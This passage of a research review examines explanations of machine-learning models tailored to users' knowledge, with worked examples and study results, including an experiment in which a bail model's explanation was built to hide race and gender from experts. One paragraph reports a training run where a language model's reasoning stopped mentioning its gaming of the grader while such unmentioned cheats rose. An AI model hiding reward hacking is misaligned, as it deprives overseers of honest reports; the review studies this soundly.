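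One of the participants' own examples is a reason not to filter out the odd factors, though this last reaction might seem to favor doing so. A sedated and paralyzed patient will have a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, because of the drugs. The clinicians said that a high predicted risk of death would worry them less if it came from that score. They could discount the prediction only because the display showed which factors contributed to it. A filter that removed clinically irrelevant factors would have hidden the reason to doubt the prediction without changing the predicted risk. The final design by Barda and colleagues groups related features for quick reading but also includes a table of each feature's contribution to the predicted risk.

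Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, after interviewing 15 nurses and doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. These clinicians used a score that warns when a patient is deteriorating, and nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it worked. The paper recommends an interface that shows which features are in the model and how much each contributes, with easy access to relevant data that the model leaves out. It also warns against suggesting diagnoses before a clinician has examined the patient. One nurse educator had seen colleagues become obsessed with sepsis when the real cause was "very, very unrelated". A short list of plausible reasons, each with an intervention beside it, could also fix clinicians' attention on the wrong cause.

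These requests are compatible, since a display can open with a few actionable items and keep the full list of contributions available. Ordering the list is harder. According to the scoping review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, health professionals preferred features grouped and ordered by their contribution to the predicted risk. A tool based on association rules cannot order them this way because it does not calculate those contributions.

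Clinicians' preferences are also a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful, because they can reflect how plausible it seems. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". A clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations for heart specialists and their colleagues, liked a SHAP chart that put the expected blood marker first, saying "That matches what I would have guessed".

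### Acceptance of clinician-friendly explanations

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. Each clinician saw advice alone, advice with raw attributions (SHAP values), and advice with an explanation in clinical language. They accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical explanation. Clinicians who trusted the system more, were more satisfied with the explanation, or found the system more usable also tended to accept more of its advice.

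Clinicians' acceptance and trust do not establish that an explanation is faithful, because a clinical explanation that misdescribed the model could also make them more willing to follow the model's advice. If that advice was wrong, greater acceptance would do harm. The result is also weak support for removing anything from an explanation, because the clinical version kept the SHAP values and added an interpretation.

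The format of the explanations may have mattered more than their content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported understanding and trusting the Occlusion-1 explanations more. When the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 did better only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggested that people mainly preferred text. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit by presenting the raw attributions in sentences, without changing which features appear.

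An explanation that clinicians like may not protect against bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

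## Methods that build the user's knowledge into the search for an explanation

The specialist who screened the diabetes rules worked from a list the software had already produced. A designer can also bring in the user's knowledge while the software is still searching for an explanation. The search then returns an explanation already suited to the user, and there is no raw version to compare it with unless someone runs the search again without that knowledge.

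### A penalty plus an incompatibility

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, give a general recipe for such searches. They start from the cost that a method already minimises, such as the distance in a counterfactual search or the error of a surrogate, and call it the penalty. They add a second cost, the incompatibility, which measures how badly a candidate explanation fits what the user knows. The search returns

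$$\arg\min_{e}\;\text{agg}\bigl(\text{penalty}_x(e),\,\text{incompatibility}_x(e,E)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $e$ is a candidate explanation, $E$ is the user's knowledge, and agg is any function that combines the two terms, such as a weighted sum. In this work, $E$ is a set of features the user is familiar with.

An explanation can be "compatible" with a user's knowledge in two opposite senses. In the first, it sticks to familiar features, and a surrogate's incompatibility is the number of unfamiliar features it uses. In the second, it adds to what the user knows, and incompatibility is the number of familiar features. Jeyasothy and colleagues argue that the first kind can increase the user's confidence in the explanation and that the second can teach the user something, and they leave the choice to the designer. Neither count depends on how much the model relies on a feature,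 so for the same model and patient, a doctor who knows the patient's weight well would tend to see weight in the first kind of explanation but not in the second.

Their own method, KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation), adopts the first reading. It looks for the changed input $e$ that alters the model's prediction at the lowest cost, where

$$\text{cost}(e)=\lVert x-e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i\notin E}(x_i-e_i)^2$$

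The first term is the squared distance from the real input. The second adds the squared distance along unfamiliar features again, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the user sets. Jeyasothy and colleagues imagine a patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary search might advise specific changes in blood sugar and carbohydrates. If the patient thinks in terms of exercise and weight, KICE would give a more understandable answer, such as running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kilograms.

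### What happens to the more influential feature

Suppose a model has two features, $a$ and $b$, measured on the same scale. Both are 0 for the person in question, and the prediction flips when $3a+b$ reaches 3. The user is familiar with $b$ but not with $a$. KICE then minimises $(1+\lambda)a^2+b^2$ along the line $3a+b=3$, which gives

$$a=\frac{9}{10+\lambda},\qquad b=\frac{3(1+\lambda)}{10+\lambda}$$

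| $\lambda$ | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Squared distance | Part of the required 3 that comes from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Very large | 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0% |

With $\lambda=0$, the ratio of the two changes is 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of the model's sensitivities to the two features. With $\lambda=8$, the ratio of the changes is 1 to 3, so a reader who takes the larger change to mark the more important feature will pick $b$, although the model still responds three times as strongly to $a$. The order of the two changes reverses when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

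The counterfactual is still true, because the search accepts only inputs that flip the prediction, and anyone can check this by entering $a=0.5$ and $b=1.5$ into the model. It may even be better advice than the original if $b$ is easier to change. But it no longer shows what the model is most sensitive to. A lender could exploit this by treating postcode as unfamiliar and choosing a large $\lambda$. Refused applicants would then get accurate advice about their missed payments but hear little about postcode.

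In this example, a reader who knows $\lambda$ and the set of familiar features can undo the distortion. Multiplying the change in $a$ by $1+\lambda$ gives 4.5 against 1.5, which restores the ratio of 3 to 1. This works because the boundary between the two predictions is a straight line. If the boundary is curved, undoing the distortion requires repeating the search with $\lambda=0$.

The second reading of compatibility would penalise $b$ instead. At $\lambda=8$ the answer would be about $a=0.99$ and $b=0.04$, so the user would learn about the unfamiliar feature and almost nothing about the familiar one. This answer emphasises the more influential feature only because the example made the unfamiliar feature the influential one.

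### The experiments with KICE

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on three standard datasets: half-moons (an artificial dataset with two features), Boston house prices, and breast cancer. No people took part, so the researchers simulated a user's knowledge by training a small decision tree on each dataset and treating the features the tree used as familiar. They compared KICE with an ordinary search for the nearest counterfactual and with a strict search that could change only familiar features.

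The strict search found no counterfactual for 20 percent of the half-moons cases and 11 percent of the breast cancer cases. These failures are the main practical argument for using a penalty instead of a ban. The averages in the table cover only the cases in which all three searches succeeded.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Squared distance: nearest | Squared distance: KICE | Squared distance: strict | Unfamiliar part: nearest | Unfamiliar part: KICE |
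|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 4 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1.48 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Boston | 1 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 2.26 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 8.82 | 10.74 | 22.42 | 7.27 | 1.25 |

On the breast cancer data, unfamiliar features made up 82 percent of the average squared distance for the nearest counterfactuals, but only 12 percent for KICE. The average squared distance was 22 percent larger for KICE. Someone who judged the explanations by the usual standard, closeness to the real case, would see a modest loss of quality and could easily miss that KICE's explanations used largely different features.

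KICE also had the lowest combined cost on every dataset, but this mostly confirms that the search works, since KICE minimises exactly that cost. Jeyasothy and colleagues chose each $\lambda$ to produce interesting results and left tests of other values and tests with real users to later work. It is therefore unknown whether people understand these counterfactuals better, or whether they assume that the feature that changes more is the more important one.

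### Why a surrogate is more at risk

*A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to surrogate models. In a surrogate search, the penalty term measures how inaccurately the surrogate describes the model, so a large enough $\lambda$ will produce a less accurate surrogate. A counterfactual must still flip the prediction whatever the value of $\lambda$, because that requirement is not part of the sum.

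In the two-feature model, the search can drop the feature that accounts for most of the variation in the output. Suppose $a$ and $b$ vary equally and independently from person to person, and let the penalty for inaccuracy be the fraction of the variation in $3a+b$ that the surrogate fails to reproduce. A surrogate that uses both features reproduces all the variation but contains one unfamiliar feature, so its total penalty is $\lambda$. A surrogate that uses only $b$ contains no unfamiliar feature but misses 90 percent of the variation, so its total penalty is 0.9. For any $\lambda$ above 0.9, the search returns the surrogate that uses only $b$. A test of the surrogate's accuracy would expose this failure. But if $a$ and $b$ usually rose and fell together, a surrogate could agree with the model's predictions while using different features from the model.

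### Choosing among rules that are all correct

In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this loss of accuracy with software that first collects rules matching the model's behavior and only then uses the user's preference to choose which to show.

The software runs every training case through the model, here a small neural network, and replaces the real outcomes with the model's predictions. It then searches for if-then rules and keeps only those with a confidence of 1.0, meaning the model gave the same prediction to every training case that met the rule's conditions. These rules would change if a hospital replaced its predictor, which closes one of the gaps in the diabetes and asthma tools.

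Many such rules can apply to one person. The user ranks a few of them, and the software looks for weights that reproduce the ranking in a score,

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_{j\in r}w_j+w_s\,\text{support}(r)+w_c\,\text{confirmation}(r)-w_l\,\frac{\text{length}(r)}{\text{maximum length}}$$

The first term adds a weight $w_j$ for each feature in the rule, so a user who prefers a certain feature will get more rules that contain it. Support means the same as in the diabetes tool, and confirmation measures how much more common the rule's conditions are among cases where the model made this prediction than among other cases. The software ranks all the remaining rules by the fitted score and shows the user the top ones. A user who dislikes the result can rank again and get a new list.

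Even when every rule is correct, the choice among them can mislead. For example, if neither feature can be negative, the model that flips when $3a+b$ reaches 3 gives a person with $a=1$ and $b=3$ the flipped prediction, and both "if $a$ is at least 1" and "if $b$ is at least 3" guarantee it. A user who prefers $b$ sees the second rule and learns nothing about $a$, to which the model is three times as sensitive. A confidence of 1.0, which Greco and colleagues say guarantees perfect fidelity, guarantees only that each rule holds for the training cases. It doesn't show which features matter most, and a new case could still be an exception.

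The tests again used simulated users, on three datasets covering customers leaving a bank, customers leaving a telephone company, and home-equity credit. Each simulated user scored rules with randomly drawn weights, using exactly the form of score that the software fits. Real people's preferences may not have that form. On average, between 1.3 and 5.4 rules scored above the user's favourite even though the user had never ranked them, depending on the dataset and the fitting method. The method can therefore introduce rules that the user had not considered. These tests measured agreement with the user's taste, so a user could be satisfied with a list that left out the most influential feature.

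The fitted weights are also a poor record of what the user wanted. In a worked example on breast tumours, the simulated user gave support a weight of 0.114 and confirmation almost none. The software gave support a weight of zero and confirmation 0.180, yet it reproduced the user's ranking of ten rules because the two measures tend to rise together. An auditor who read those weights would wrongly conclude that the user valued confirmation over support, much as a reader of a bad surrogate misunderstands a model.

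*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* describes a related method that represents a user's expertise as weights on a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the links between them. None of these methods changes the model.

### Looking for a different model

*EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changes the model instead. Many tasks have a Rashomon set, a large group of models that predict about equally well but rely on different features. EXAGREE searches this set for a model whose ranking of features is close to the one a stakeholder, such as a doctor or a loan applicant, would like to see.

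Li and colleagues measure faithfulness as the rank correlation between the displayed ranking and the model's true ranking, and plausibility as the correlation between the displayed ranking and the stakeholder's. If the model's ranking differs from the stakeholder's, no displayed ranking can be perfect on both measures. Changing the explanation can't remove this tradeoff, but a different model may have a ranking closer to the stakeholder's.

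EXAGREE creates variants of a trained reference model by inserting a layer that alters the inputs. It keeps the variants whose prediction error, measured by the loss used in training, is at most 5 percent above the reference model's. For each variant, it replaces one feature at a time with random values and records how much the error rises, which gives a ranking of features for the model as a whole. A second neural network learns to predict these rankings from the inserted layer, so that the software can adjust the layer step by step toward the stakeholder's ranking. Finally, the software calculates the selected model's feature importances directly, without the second network.

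Sometimes no model in the group can match the user's desired ranking of features. If one feature's highest importance across these models is below another's lowest, no model can rank the first above the second. On a German credit dataset, the selected model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.25 with the desired one.

The reported improvements need some care. Li and colleagues used the weights of a logistic regression, a simple additive model, as a stand-in for what a stakeholder wants, and they report average gains in plausibility of up to 0.43 on six datasets. That average includes comparisons with a random ranking and with other explanation methods. Comparing the original network with the selected model under the same importance measure isolates the effect of changing the model:

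| Dataset | Original network | Selected model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The gains are small on half of the datasets. A separate test used logistic regression as the reference model, and its faithfulness score compared the selected model's explanation with the original regression's weights. A high score in this test shows that the selected model resembles the original, but not how well the explanation describes the selected model. That description is what matters to people if the selected model makes decisions about them.

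### Changing a model and changing its description

A new model can give people different decisions. Suppose $a$ and $b$ were equal for everyone in the training data. A model that flips when $a+3b$ reaches 3 would make the same predictions as the original on that data, and an explanation that put $b$ first would be faithful to the new model. But for a later applicant with $a=1$ and $b=0$, only the original model would flip its prediction. Rewriting the explanation would not have changed either model's prediction. The two ways of removing asthma from the pneumonia example differed in the same way.

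The credit officer who thought postcode a weak predictor would learn more from searching for another model than from applying a relevance weight. If the officer found an equally accurate model that relied less on postcode, the bank could adopt it, score the applicant again and report the real reasons for the new result. If the officer found none, that would show that the models searched needed postcode to stay accurate. A weight of 0.1 would move postcode down the list in either case, so the officer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

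This only works if the model that supplies the explanation also makes the decision. If a bank searched for a model whose feature ranking matched its officers' knowledge, displayed that ranking and kept the old model in service, the explanation would still be misleading. A low rank for postcode also needs checking, because the model might get much the same information from shopping habits. An officer who objected to the use of postcode might object to that too.

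*Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses expert knowledge both while developers build the model and when software generates the explanation. A record of which decisions were made at each stage would matter here, because only decisions made while building the model can change what it relies on.

Training pressure on a language model's explanations can also change what the model discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with gaming the grading became 61 percent less common, but the share of such cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the training process could not see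 the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

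## Experiments in which people chose the features an explanation shows

Researchers tested KICE and PREF-XAI on simulated users, so the results could not show whether tailored explanations help real people. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with people, which are the main evidence in favor of tailoring. In one comparison, participants who saw tailored explanations judged more cases correctly and accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

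Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Next to each review, the screen showed an AI's prediction and an explanation. For the AI, the researchers adapted the language model BERT to the task with only 200 reviews, so that it would make mistakes. It was right on 85.2 percent of test reviews, while the best models reached almost 95 percent. LIME picked the ten words with the most influence on each prediction. Words that counted toward a positive prediction appeared in blue and those toward a negative one in red, with darker shades for stronger influence.

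### How the software learned which words to keep

Before the main task, some participants saw ten other reviews and told the software which words they considered relevant. In the open-ended version, they wrote the words they would use to judge each review. In the critique version, they saw the words LIME had highlighted and said whether each should count. For the second experiment, the researchers took a majority vote over all the critiques from the first experiment and used it for new participants, who gave no input.

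Ten reviews contain only a small part of the vocabulary, so the software had to predict which other words each person would consider relevant. It fitted a logistic regression to about 100 labelled words per person, using lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. If someone picked "excellent", the software would therefore probably treat "superb" as relevant too. Its examples of irrelevant words were random words the person had not selected. Lai and colleagues did not rely on participants' explicit disagreements because participants tended to reject any word that pointed against the review's overall sentiment, such as a critical word in a favorable review.

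In the main task, the software grayed out highlighted words that it predicted the person would consider irrelevant. Readers could still see that a gray word was among the ten most influential, but they could no longer see the color showing the direction of its influence. Lai and colleagues also discuss hiding such words completely, which would make the explanation simpler but lose information about how the model works.

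### Two studies and one gain in accuracy

The first study split 118 participants into three groups of about 40. One group saw LIME's original explanations, another saw selective explanations based on their own open-ended choices, and the third saw selective explanations based on their own critiques. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Selective explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.09), speed (p = 0.06) or over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong predictions that people accepted (p = 0.06), at the usual 0.05 level. The open-ended group tended to have the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance.

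Poor input may explain part of this. Participants in the open-ended group supplied 11.1 different words on average, compared with 51.9 in the critique group, and the open-ended group's ten most common choices included no negative words. The software often grayed out even "best" and "like" for this group. The critique group's choices included "annoying" and "waste", but the software still often grayed out "not", "no" and "bad" for them.

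The second study had 161 participants in four groups. Two groups judged the same 20 reviews as before, and two judged reviews drawn at random, again with the AI wrong on half. In each pair, one group saw the original explanations and the other saw selective explanations based on the majority vote. The table gives the results for the random reviews.

| Measure | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
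|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer when the AI was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer when the AI was right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

Selective explanations significantly ​increased people's accuracy and reduced their over-reliance, in the statistical sense, and nearly all of the extra accuracy came from rejecting wrong predictions. But the AI was wrong far more often in the experiment than in ordinary use, where its error rate was about 15 percent. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates in ordinary use as in the experiment, selective explanations would raise their accuracy from 88 to 91 percent, a gain of 3 points instead of the experiment's 7.

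On the fixed set of reviews, selective explanations again brought no significant improvement, and accuracy tended to fall slightly. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reviews, because participants' mistakes in the first study were concentrated on two of the 20. A random sample gives a better estimate of the average effect, but the evidence that selective explanations improve decisions comes from one comparison between two groups of about 40 people. Lai and colleagues did not test personal choices on random reviews, so a user's own selection might not help as much as a panel's.

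Neither study included a group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so selective explanations may only have reduced harm that the original explanations caused. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the AI's prediction before its explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy, but the explanation only made them more confident.

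Participants in the first study who had given their own input found the AI more useful but the work more mentally demanding. Neither effect appeared in the second study, where the input came from other people. Lai and colleagues conclude that people valued having a say in the explanation. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that the benefits of giving feedback in earlier studies appeared in tasks without a single correct answer, where feedback moved the system closer to the user's own view.

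### Why gray words exposed mistakes

One review in the first study praised a singer's performance, but the AI classed it as negative. The highlighted words included "this" and "to", both marked as negative. In Lai and colleagues' example, the critique version grayed these words out, while the open-ended version left them colored. More people accepted the wrong prediction in the open-ended group than in the critique group.

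Suppose LIME highlights ten equally influential words in such a review, six red and four blue. If three of the red words are "this", "to" and "is", graying them out leaves three red words and four blue. The colored words now favor the correct answer, so a reader is more likely to reject the prediction. But they no longer explain the prediction, because the three gray words tipped the model toward the wrong answer. The real effect was weaker on average. When the AI was wrong, most of the words that stayed highlighted still supported its mistake.

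The extra help came from the panel, whose members knew which words express an opinion about a film. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish between knowing the right answer, knowing what the model will answer, and knowing whether the model is wrong. They prove that once people can see a prediction, an explanation based only on the model cannot help them work out the right answer or whether the model is wrong unless they also know something about the task. An alien who knew no human language could learn that a model associates "basketball" with sports, but could not judge whether that made sense. Chen and colleagues recommend adding information about the task to explanations. The panel's choices do this, so the reader sees a mixture of what the model used and what other people think it should have used.

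Lai and colleagues suggest that the gray words may also have helped, by showing readers that the model had used words people considered irrelevant. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the remaining colored words. A follow-up could show one group explanations with the irrelevant words removed completely, and another group highlights on every word the panel considered relevant, whether or not the model had used it. If the second group did equally well, the improvement would not depend on explaining the model.

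The improvement may also depend on how well people know the task. Most fluent readers can recognise praise, but Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether selection would help if the people choosing the features knew little about the task. They suggest asking experts. Even an expert's choice could mislead people in lending, where a feature that seems relevant can support a wrong prediction as easily as a right one.

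People may also agree with a prediction simply because its explanation fits their expectations. Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000, using predictions and explanations the researchers had constructed. Seventy participants expected both age and education to raise income, and education to matter more. They agreed with 90.7 percent of predictions when the explanation highlighted education, but with 83.6 percent of the same predictions when it highlighted age. Someone who replaced age with education in an explanation could therefore increase agreement without making any prediction more accurate.

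### Deciding well and understanding the model

Lai and colleagues measured understanding with a single statement, "I feel I had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions", which participants rated on a five-point scale. Ratings were higher with selective explanations in both studies, although the result for the open-ended group was borderline. They were higher even for the fixed reviews in the second study, where decisions did not improve. Neither this self-reported feeling nor the accuracy scores, which measure how well people judged reviews, can show whether anyone understood the model better.

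Researchers can test such understanding directly. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, some of which asked people to predict the model's output, change an input so that the output changed, or name the most influential feature. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. For the review of the singer, a researcher could delete "this" and "to" and ask participants whether the AI would become more favorable. People who had seen both words in red would have reason to say yes, while those who had seen them in gray might think the AI had ignored them and say no.

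*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar test with line graphs. Participants see graphs with highlighting on the parts that supposedly mattered to an AI, and learn from feedback how it classifies the graphs. They then predict its classifications without feedback. The researchers vary how accurately the highlighting marks the part the AI uses. The same design could compare original and selective explanations of film reviews.

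A feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for such tests. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people consistently say ordinary counterfactual explanations help them understand a model, but that several studies with objective tests found no improvement. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised participants' perceived understanding of an AI, and those whose perceived understanding rose more also came to trust the AI more. If selective explanations have the same effect, they could increase people's trust in a model without improving their understanding of it.

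*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead proposes judging explanations by how much they can improve performance on a concrete task. It describes faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. The result on random reviews is a success by this standard, which suits someone choosing a film. But a developer who wants to repair the classifier needs to know that it relies on "this" and "to". A refused loan applicant who wants to challenge the decision also needs to know what the model used, even if a tailored list would help a loan officer make better decisions.

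### Whether a user could notice a wrong feature

The software grayed words out instead of removing them, so an attentive participant could still have noticed that the AI relied on "this". The same design would have kept "Posting" visible in the explanation of the religion classifier. But the explanations showed only the ten most influential words, and Lai and colleagues do not report asking participants what they thought gray meant.

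People often misread what an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people. Feature importance lists were among the easiest to understand, but also among the most likely to lead people to conclusions the explanation did not support. Participants who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident.

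In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation did not answer a question, participants rarely said so and usually inferred an answer from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important to the original prediction. Readers of KICE's counterfactuals could easily make the same mistake.

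Showing the nine participants all three explanations together did not reliably correct their mistakes, so printing the raw explanation beside an edited one may not be enough either. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users which questions the current explanation cannot answer, then provides one that can. In a test with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A short note about gray words might help in a similar way, for example, "The AI used these words, but our reviewers considered them irrelevant."

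Lai and colleagues acknowledge "a fundamental tension between selectivity and faithfulness" and call for research on when selection makes people miss information. They also ask how to choose a representative panel and how to stop developers from deliberately misrepresenting its views. They designed their software on the assumption that a word is equally relevant in every review, which may not hold for features such as income or age, whose influence can change from case to case.

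*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a system that chooses between types of explanation based on which types a user likes and how well the user performs with each. Participants preferred this balance to no personalization. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes selecting a model's input features partly by how understandable they are, which changes the model as well as its explanation.

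## A bail model that experts trusted once race and gender left its explanation

Lai and colleagues asked for research on when selected explanations make people miss information. Three years earlier, in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) had deliberately produced that effect in an experiment. They built a model that law students would reject if they saw its rules, then explained it with features the students approved of. Most of the students who saw that explanation said they would trust the model.

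### A model built to be rejected

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free on bail or must wait in jail for trial. The judge should release only people who are not expected to flee or commit another crime, and a model could help by predicting who will. The experiment used data on about 32,000 defendants whom several state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The 37 features covered age, race, gender, family, housing, the current charge and the criminal record. Defendants counted as risky if they fled or committed a new crime after release.

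Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity. Each student marked which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, by a clear margin, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

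The researchers then built a model that went against all four wishes. It used race and gender, ignored the two wanted features, and was right about 83 percent of the defendants in a test set. Lakkaraju and Bastani print its few if-then rules in full. For defendants who are not African American, the rules use earlier felonies, earlier convictions and active criminal cases. For African American defendants, no rule uses a criminal record. Among them, a man who does not pay rent is classified as risky, and so is anyone who has no college education and does not live with a partner. A Black defendant with no convictions can therefore meet a condition for "risky" and none for "not risky", while a defendant of any other race with no convictions always meets a condition for "not risky".

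Software with access only to the model's predictions then produced three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that imitated the model. They differed in which features the software had to use or avoid. For the one designed to mislead, called the tailored explanation below, the software had to avoid race and gender and was rewarded for using the two wanted features. Its rules first sort defendants by the seriousness of the current charge and the number of earlier arrests. For example, they classify someone as risky if that person is charged with a felony, has an earlier arrest and once missed a court date. The rules look like a sensible summary of how a careful judge might think.

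### Who trusted the model

Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model "enough to deploy it". All read a warning that explanations show correlations, not causes.

| What the participant saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model on test cases | Would trust the model |
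|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Tailored explanation | Absent | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations matched the model almost equally well, so differences in accuracy cannot account for the differences in trust. The students' written reasons also suggest that race and gender were their main consideration.

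The groups were tiny. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give their sizes, but the percentages who trusted the model fit 1 person in 11, 1 in 10, 7 in 10 and 8 in 9. On those numbers, about 2 of the 21 people who saw race and gender trusted the model, against 15 of the 19 who did not see them. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide. But the gap between 70 and 88 percent comes down to one or two people, so the experiment cannot show that adding the wanted features increased trust. The paper's headline figure, that the tailored explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, is also fragile, since it would have fallen to about 4.9 if one more person had trusted the model after reading its rules.

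The participants were students, not judges, and they weren't deciding real defendants' cases. The yes-or-no question also didn't measure how strongly they trusted the model. A judge who used such a model for months might notice odd predictions that no explanation accounted for. The result therefore mainly applies to reviews done before a model is approved, which is also when an organisation is most likely to ask experts for their opinion.

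### Why close agreement gave no protection

The tailored explanation matched the model on 98.2 percent of test cases, but Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a 100 percent match would not guarantee that it was roughly right.

Take a feature $x_1$ that readers want a model to use and a feature $x_2$ that they want it to ignore, and suppose that the two have the same value for every person. The model and its explanation are

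$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_2\ge 0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_1\ge 0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model $B$ uses only the unwanted feature, and the explanation $E$ contains only the wanted one. Because $x_1=x_2$ for everyone, $B$ and $E$ always give the same answer. For a person with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, $E$ would give 1 and $B$ would give 0. But the data contain no such person, so checking a million more cases from the same source would still show perfect agreement.

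Real features rarely coincide exactly, and the paper gives a more general condition based on three quantities. The first is how often the model disagrees with the best simple explanation when all features are allowed. The second is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that respects the readers' wishes about features. The third is the accuracy lost when a simple explanation of that substitute must respect those wishes too. If the first, twice the second, and the third add up to no more than the disagreement readers will tolerate, some explanation will satisfy the readers and mislead them. For example, if the quantities are 1, 1.5 and 0.5 percent, the total is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 percent, so readers who accept 95 percent agreement can be fooled. The second quantity counts twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back.

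The condition holds when the permitted features contain enough information to replace the forbidden ones. In the bail data, housing, family, education and criminal record evidently did. The explanation only had to reproduce a choice between "risky" and "not risky", so these features didn't have to reveal each defendant's race.

High agreement can also be easier to reach than it seems, because both the model and the tailored explanation label a defendant "not risky" when no rule applies. If a model labelled only 10 percent of defendants risky, an explanation that labelled nobody risky would still agree with it 90 percent of the time. A high average can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that simple surrogates built around single cases agreed with the model better over a wide neighbourhood than close to the case they were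 meant to explain.

### The same mistake in the other direction

An explanation can also include race even if the model does not use it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a large effect in that model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so ProPublica's model could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use race to compute them.

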